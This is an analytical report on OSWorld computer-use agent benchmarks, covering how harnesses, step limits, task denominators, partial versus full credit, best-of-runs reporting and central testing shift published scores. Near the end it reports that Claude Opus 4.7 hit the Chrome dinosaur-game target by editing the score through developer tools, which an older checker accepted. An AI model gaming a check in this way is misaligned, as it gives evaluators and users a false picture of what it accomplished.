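Many of the combinations are also unrealistic. Nobody who had tried Qwen3.8 Flash Next would choose the primitive API with one screenshot and no full history, yet that configuration counts as much in the averages as a sensible one. Claude Fable 5's score of 14.29 shows how badly a model can do in a configuration that suits it poorly, but is little guide to what a competent team would get from it.

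In another respect, the study may understate how much real harnesses differ. Its prompt forbids the model to work on files directly or use a command line, while many laboratories allow both, and none of the 126 configurations includes a difference as large as adding these tools. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), for example, tested a model on OSWorld-Verified with a harness built for Kimi, then added a command line and a file editor so that the model could change documents without opening a program.

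### Scores from different laboratories

A laboratory that tests its own model normally uses a harness that suits it, so published scores should be closer to the "Best" column than to the averages. In that column, six of the eight models are within 7 points of each other, and Kimi K3 comes first. By average score, the same six span 30 points, and Kimi K3 comes last among them. The ranking by best score suits a customer who will use each model in its developer's own product. The ranking by average score is more relevant to a company that wants to put a model into software it has already built.

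Even a developer's own harness can give its model a misleading score. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company fixed a bug in the screen-zoom tool used in its OSWorld-Verified tests and raised the limit on each response from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested Claude Mythos Preview and found that the score it had been reporting was too low.

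Small gaps between laboratories' scores are therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% for its model on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0 and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran its own model but took the Claude score from the benchmark's official leaderboard. According to *EnvOS* (2026), OSWorld 2.0 connects Claude through Anthropic's computer-use tool and other models through PyAutoGUI code. The 2.4-point difference could easily come from how the models were connected.

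Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. Their evidence comes mostly from coding, but Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on the desktop. If *B* is the score of model *M* under harness *H*, its total variance splits into two parts:

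$$\text{Var}(B)=\text{Var}_M\big(\text{E}_H[B]\big)+\text{E}_M\big(\text{Var}_H[B]\big)$$

The first part comes from differences between the models' averages, and the second from each model's variation across harnesses. For all eight models, the two parts are about 511 and 322, so the model matters more. Without Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K2.6, which are far behind the others, the parts are about 94 and 275, so the harness matters almost three times as much. This supports the argument when the models have similar ability, although the unrealistic configurations inflate the second part.

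Results from other kinds of task are less dramatic. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on command-line tasks and found no average difference between any two harnesses, although one pairing with a DeepSeek model differed by 14 points. Command-line tasks don't involve the screen coordinates that caused much of the trouble for Qwen. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agree across harnesses, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on reproducing research results, but 0.151 for OnlineMind2Web, where agents use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

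Requiring every laboratory to use one shared harness would make scores comparable, but the choice of harness would still favour some models. The primitive API would favour Kimi K3, and the unified-schema API would favour Qwen. Zhang and colleagues accept a single shared harness as one valid method and propose testing every model in several harnesses as the other. Two laboratories would need at least four results for this, from testing each model in its own harness and in its competitor's. If one model leads in both, its lead probably doesn't depend on the harness. If the lead changes with the harness, as it did between Kimi K3 and Qwen, neither laboratory can claim to have the better model without specifying the harness.

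## The OSWorld leaderboard: step budgets, task counts and who runs the test

A larger step budget can more than double a score with the same model and harness. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 9.1% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 17.2% with 50 and 23.0% with 100.

XLANG Lab tested other agents at the same limits. The figures below come from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by Yutori, a company that develops GUI agents.

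| Agent | Can run code | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | No | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| CoAct-1 | Yes | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B | Yes | 46.9% | 48.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No | 4.4% | – | 5.0% |

The step limit can change which agent scores higher. AutoGLM-OS-9B leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4 points with 15 steps but trails it by 10 with 50. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gains almost nothing from 85 extra steps, so it must fail most tasks for reasons other than running out of steps.

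A higher step limit can also go with a lower score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50, but each figure comes from one run, so the drop could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the drop for OpenCUA-7B, from 28.2% to 26.6%, because each limit was run three times, with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less. The checker examines the machine even when the agent has run out of steps. An agent that completes the task but doesn't stop can therefore pass with a 50-step limit, yet undo its work if allowed 100.

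Step budgets still change results in 2026. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, lists results for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 4.6% of the tasks with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at every limit. GPT-5.5 averaged about 95 steps per task, so it seldom needed more than 150, whereas Claude averaged 318. Someone who saw only the 150-step results would conclude that GPT-5.5 completes almost three times as many tasks as Claude.

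Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) includes the company's own agent, Navigator n2, which earned 45.5%, 62.0% and 65.2% of the available credit at the three step limits. GPT-5.5 earned 46.7%, 49.5% and 49.5%. Navigator n2 trails by about 1 point at 150 steps and leads by about 16 at 500.

Labs have a financial reason to choose a low step limit. Running all 108 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 costs about \$1,030 at 150 steps, roughly a quarter of the cost at 500.

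### Why a low limit costs so many tasks

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar and colleagues counted the minimum number of clicks, text entries and keyboard commands each OSWorld task needs. The median is 6, according to Epoch AI's summary of their work. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, needs 104.

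Given these counts, an agent that takes one action per step can complete at most 88% of the tasks with a 20-step limit and at most 95% with a 50-step limit.

Agents rarely take the shortest route, so the real ceiling is lower. If an agent used three steps for every action a task needs, because it scrolls, opens wrong menus and checks its work, the median task would take 18 steps, and a limit of 15 would rule out at least half the benchmark. A limit of 100 would rule out only the 5% to 12% of tasks that need more than 33 actions.

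This probably explains much of o3's improvement. The model gained 13.9 points when its step limit rose from 15 to 100, more than it could have gained by completing every task that needs over 20 actions. Some of the gain must therefore have come from shorter tasks on which o3 had run out of steps.

Epoch AI doesn't expect task length to explain much of the difference between models, because long tasks are rare. That is reasonable when every model has 100 steps, but with only 15, an agent that makes a few mistakes can run out of steps even on an ordinary task.

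### What counts as a step

A limit of 50 steps can mean 50 clicks or 50 model responses with several clicks in each. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps and 482 tool calls per task, or 4.7 calls per step. At that rate, a 500-step budget would allow about 2,340 calls, compared with 500 for an agent restricted to one call per step.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks with several calls per step and 18.5% with one. The larger number of possible actions may not be the reason for the difference, because the model averaged 190 steps in the one-call version, well below the limit.

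An agent that writes code can fit even more actions into one step. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes a task in which the agent must reach a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game. Simular's agent, Sai, wrote a program that monitored the screen and made the dinosaur jump. In a single call, the program played for 93 seconds and made 96 jumps. Sai needed 23 turns for the whole task, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 46 and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 201. A 150-step limit would have stopped Claude before it finished, but would have counted Sai's 96 jumps as one step.

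A time limit avoids having to define a step but makes the score depend on speed. With OSWorld 2.0's 3-second pause after each action and a limit of 30 minutes, a model that takes 5 seconds to respond would get 225 steps, and one that takes 25 seconds would get 64. The same model could also score lower when its provider's servers are busy.

OpenAI estimates how long its agents take on OSWorld 2.0 by simulating their response times. The estimates are about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents and tracks their results. A one-hour limit would probably cut off many more of Sol's attempts than Astra's. A step budget has the opposite weakness, because a model can think for ten minutes before each click without lowering its score.

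### 361 or 369 tasks

Suppose an agent completes 250 OSWorld tasks and none of the eight that need Google Drive. Its score depends on whether the laboratory counts those eight:

$$\frac{250}{369}=67.8\%\qquad\frac{250}{361}=69.3\%$$

Leaving out the Google Drive tasks raises the score by 1.5 points, even though the agent did nothing differently. An agent that could complete all eight would score slightly higher with them included, at 258 out of 369, or 69.9%.

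Under OSWorld's instructions, laboratories should state how many tasks they used, but the leaderboard has no column for this. Most evaluations use 361 tasks, according to Epoch AI, but a reader comparing two entries 1 point apart cannot tell whether both used the same number.

Tasks that never start can also change the denominator, since OSWorld's results script counts only attempted tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case of this problem on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and business tasks. Anthropic's scores for two models were about 3 points above those on the public leaderboard, mainly because the benchmark's harness had recorded nothing for some attempts and the leaderboard had counted them as failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had 11 such attempts out of 324, and excluding them raises its public score from 76.2% to about 78.9%.

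Something similar may have happened on Snorkel AI's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, where the top entry, Claude Opus 5, has a full-completion rate of 44.33%. One run of 108 tasks cannot produce that figure, because 47 successes would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. The only fraction with a denominator of 108 or less that rounds to 44.33% is 43 out of 97. If 11 tasks were left out and the agent would have failed them all, its score on 108 tasks would be 39.8%.

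### How to read the verified leaderboard

Xie and colleagues publish the verified OSWorld results separately from scores that developers report themselves. These entries, all with a limit of 100 steps, show how much the conditions vary even among verified results:

| Entry | Score | Can run code | Attempts per task | Runs of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yes | 1 | 1 |
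| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | No | 1 | 1 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | No | 1 | 2 |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | No | 1 | 1 |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | Yes | 1 | 5 |

The first-place entry is an agentic framework, which organises one or more models into a workflow, and it can run code as well as click. Pointer Agent's framework, which includes code, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72.1% to 81.5%. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld tasks with the command line alone, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with code.

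A "No" in the code column means only that the harness provides no separate tool for running code. Epoch AI found that, in a run without such a tool, Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded Python packages for editing spreadsheets.

Nine of the ten highest entries are each based on a single run. The leaderboard lists their standard deviation as 0.0, although one run cannot show any variation. Holo3, the only one of the ten with two runs, has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so its two scores must have been at least 3 points apart. Readers could easily take Holo3 for the least stable of the ten, but the variation of the other nine is unknown.

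The effect of multiple attempts is clearest for Agent S3 with GPT-5, because the leaderboard lists results for both single and multiple attempts. With one attempt per task, it scored 62.6%, averaged over ten runs. When it made ten attempts at each task and a model judged which was best, it scored 69.9%. Perfect selection would have scored about 78%, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that GPT-5 with this harness completed that share of tasks at least once in ten runs.

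Simular (2025) announced that its agent had overtaken people on OSWorld, scoring 72.6% with ten attempts per task against the human score of 72.36%. The lead is smaller than the value of one task. With a single attempt per task and Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the agent scored 66.0%. A laboratory can easily run ten attempts and keep the best because it can copy and reset the virtual machine, but a user cannot do the same with a task such as sending an email.

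### Full completion and partial credit

In June 2026, the best agent in the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In August, Simular announced a "success rate" of 73% for Sai, but that figure measures something different. Simular's own chart labels it as a partial score and gives a full-completion rate of 28.25%.

The partial score gives credit for each of a task's checks that passes, even if others fail. On the same measures, the change since June was much smaller:

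| Agent | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Sai, August | 73.0% | 28.25% |

If *B* is the full-completion rate and *q* is the average credit on unfinished tasks, the partial score is

$$P=B+(1-B)q$$

This gives a *q* of about 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 62% for Sai. Much of Sai's higher partial score therefore came from getting further on tasks it did not finish.

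The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use an agent. Cross (2026) concluded in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention, but the actual share was little more than a quarter. A partly finished expense claim may take longer to correct than a new one takes to write.

Epoch AI charts full completion for OSWorld 2.0, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that measure separates weaker agents better. MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6, for example, tie at 4.6% on full completion. Partial scores are also less sensitive to faulty checkers. If each task had 27 checks, and each check had an independent 0.5% chance of rejecting correct work, an agent that did everything right would lose about 0.5 percentage points from its partial score and nearly 13 from its full-completion rate.

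### What the laboratories state

Anthropic gives its test conditions for OSWorld 2.0 in the Claude Fable 5.1 system card. The other columns are based on Steel.dev's notes on each company's announcement. A dash marks a condition missing from the card or the notes.

| Condition | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
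| Partial score | 77.9% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Full completion | 41.7% | – | – | 32.0% |
| Benchmark release | August, with later fixes | August | August | August |
| Tasks | 108 | Offline subset | Offline subset | – |
| Step budget | 500 | – | 500 | – |
| Runs | Average of five | – | Best of three | – |
| Several calls per step | – | – | Yes | – |
| Model that grades open-ended work | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | – |

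Google reports its best run, which gives a higher score than an average would. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If Gemini's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, this adds about 1.7 points.

OpenAI and Google also leave out tasks that need the open web. This makes their results easier to reproduce, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% in OpenAI's original announcement and 65.7% on the offline subset of the August release. Both the release and the selection of tasks changed, so the two scores are not enough to tell which change mattered.

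Anthropic gives the fullest account. Unusually, it tested Claude Fable 5.1 with the safeguards that block potentially dangerous requests, and gave the model zero on any OSWorld task where they intervened. The score therefore reflects the product that customers get, and probably understates the model's ability to use a computer. Anthropic does not state how many tasks the safeguards affected.

The choice of grader can also affect scores, because 11.5% of the available credit in OSWorld 2.0 depends on a model's grading. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8.

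Claude Opus 5 shows how far these conditions can move a single model's score:

| Result | Tasks | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Release not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Benchmark's developers, in OpenAI's table | Offline subset | 70.2% | – |
| Anthropic, first result | Earlier release | 70.6% | – |
| Anthropic, repeated test | August release with later fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
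| Snorkel AI, higher entry | Probably OSWorld 2.1 | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The partial scores span more than 9 points, while the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the previous table is about 5. Snorkel AI lists both of its results at maximum effort without saying how they differ. The higher one matches Simular's figure for OSWorld 2.1, so Snorkel AI's two results probably come from different releases of the benchmark.

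Sai's full-completion rate also rose by about 13 points, to 41.7%, when Simular tested it on OSWorld 2.1 in October. Two unrelated agents made nearly the same gain, which suggests that much of it came from the new OSWorld release, although Simular may also have improved Sai in the meantime.

New releases can also lower scores. In Chrome's dinosaur game, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target by editing the score in the browser's developer tools. An older checker accepted this, but according to Simular, the current one gives zero to any run that opens those tools.

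### Who should run the test?

XLANG Lab argues that it should run the tests itself, partly because laboratories have made private repairs to their copies of OSWorld and the copies now differ. A laboratory gains nothing by reporting a fault it has already fixed for itself. When one operator runs all the tests, all agents get the same tasks and the same type of machine, and each repair applies to everyone. XLANG Lab can run up to 50 virtual machines at once, so a full test takes minutes.

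To get a verified result, developers arrange a meeting with XLANG Lab and let it run and publish their agent's code. They can keep the model private, but a company whose product is the harness may still be unwilling to publish its code. "Trusted" institutions can instead get a verified result by sending records of tests they ran themselves, and the leaderboard does not indicate which results these are.

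Central testing also takes time. R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's own OSWorld-Verified score for Claude Fable 5 in June, and the verified result is dated 1 August. Yutori noted in early September that the official OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, though it had collected about 15 newer results from other sources.

Many important models never appear on the leaderboard. In the August copy of the OSWorld-Verified results, OpenAI's only entries for models without an added framework date from July 2025, and Google has none. Comparing the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore requires using self-reported scores.

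Those scores are not necessarily inflated. Where a developer and an outside tester both published a result, the two were usually close:

| Model and measure | Developer's result | Outside or verified result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 partial score | 55.7% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OSWorld 2.0 partial score | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 partial score | 70.6% | 68.3% |

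Three of the four pairs differ by a point or less, which is within normal variation between runs. The evidence is limited because the verified Fable result could be based on Anthropic's own records, and developers whose results are hard to reproduce may avoid outside tests.

Relying on one operator also creates a conflict of interest. The University of Hong Kong, where XLANG Lab is based, helped develop several agents on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, including OpenCUA. Snorkel AI and Simular contributed to OSWorld 2.0, and Simular sells an agent that it tests on the benchmark. These ties are not evidence of unfair treatment, but an operator who knows a benchmark's checkers well could build a better agent for it without cheating.

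Central testing can also hide faults in the test setup. If the operator's machine image contains a fault, such as the empty battery folder in OSWorld, every agent fails the task, and there are no results from a second laboratory to reveal the problem. XLANG Lab recommends that future benchmarks maintain both central and independent testing.

XLANG Lab publishes the records of all verified runs, which reduces the need to trust it. Outsiders can look for correct work that the checker rejected, as Dong and colleagues did, without paying for new runs. But nobody can tell from the records whether a trusted institution ran the benchmark three times and sent only the best result. XLANG Lab can rule that out only for runs it starts itself.
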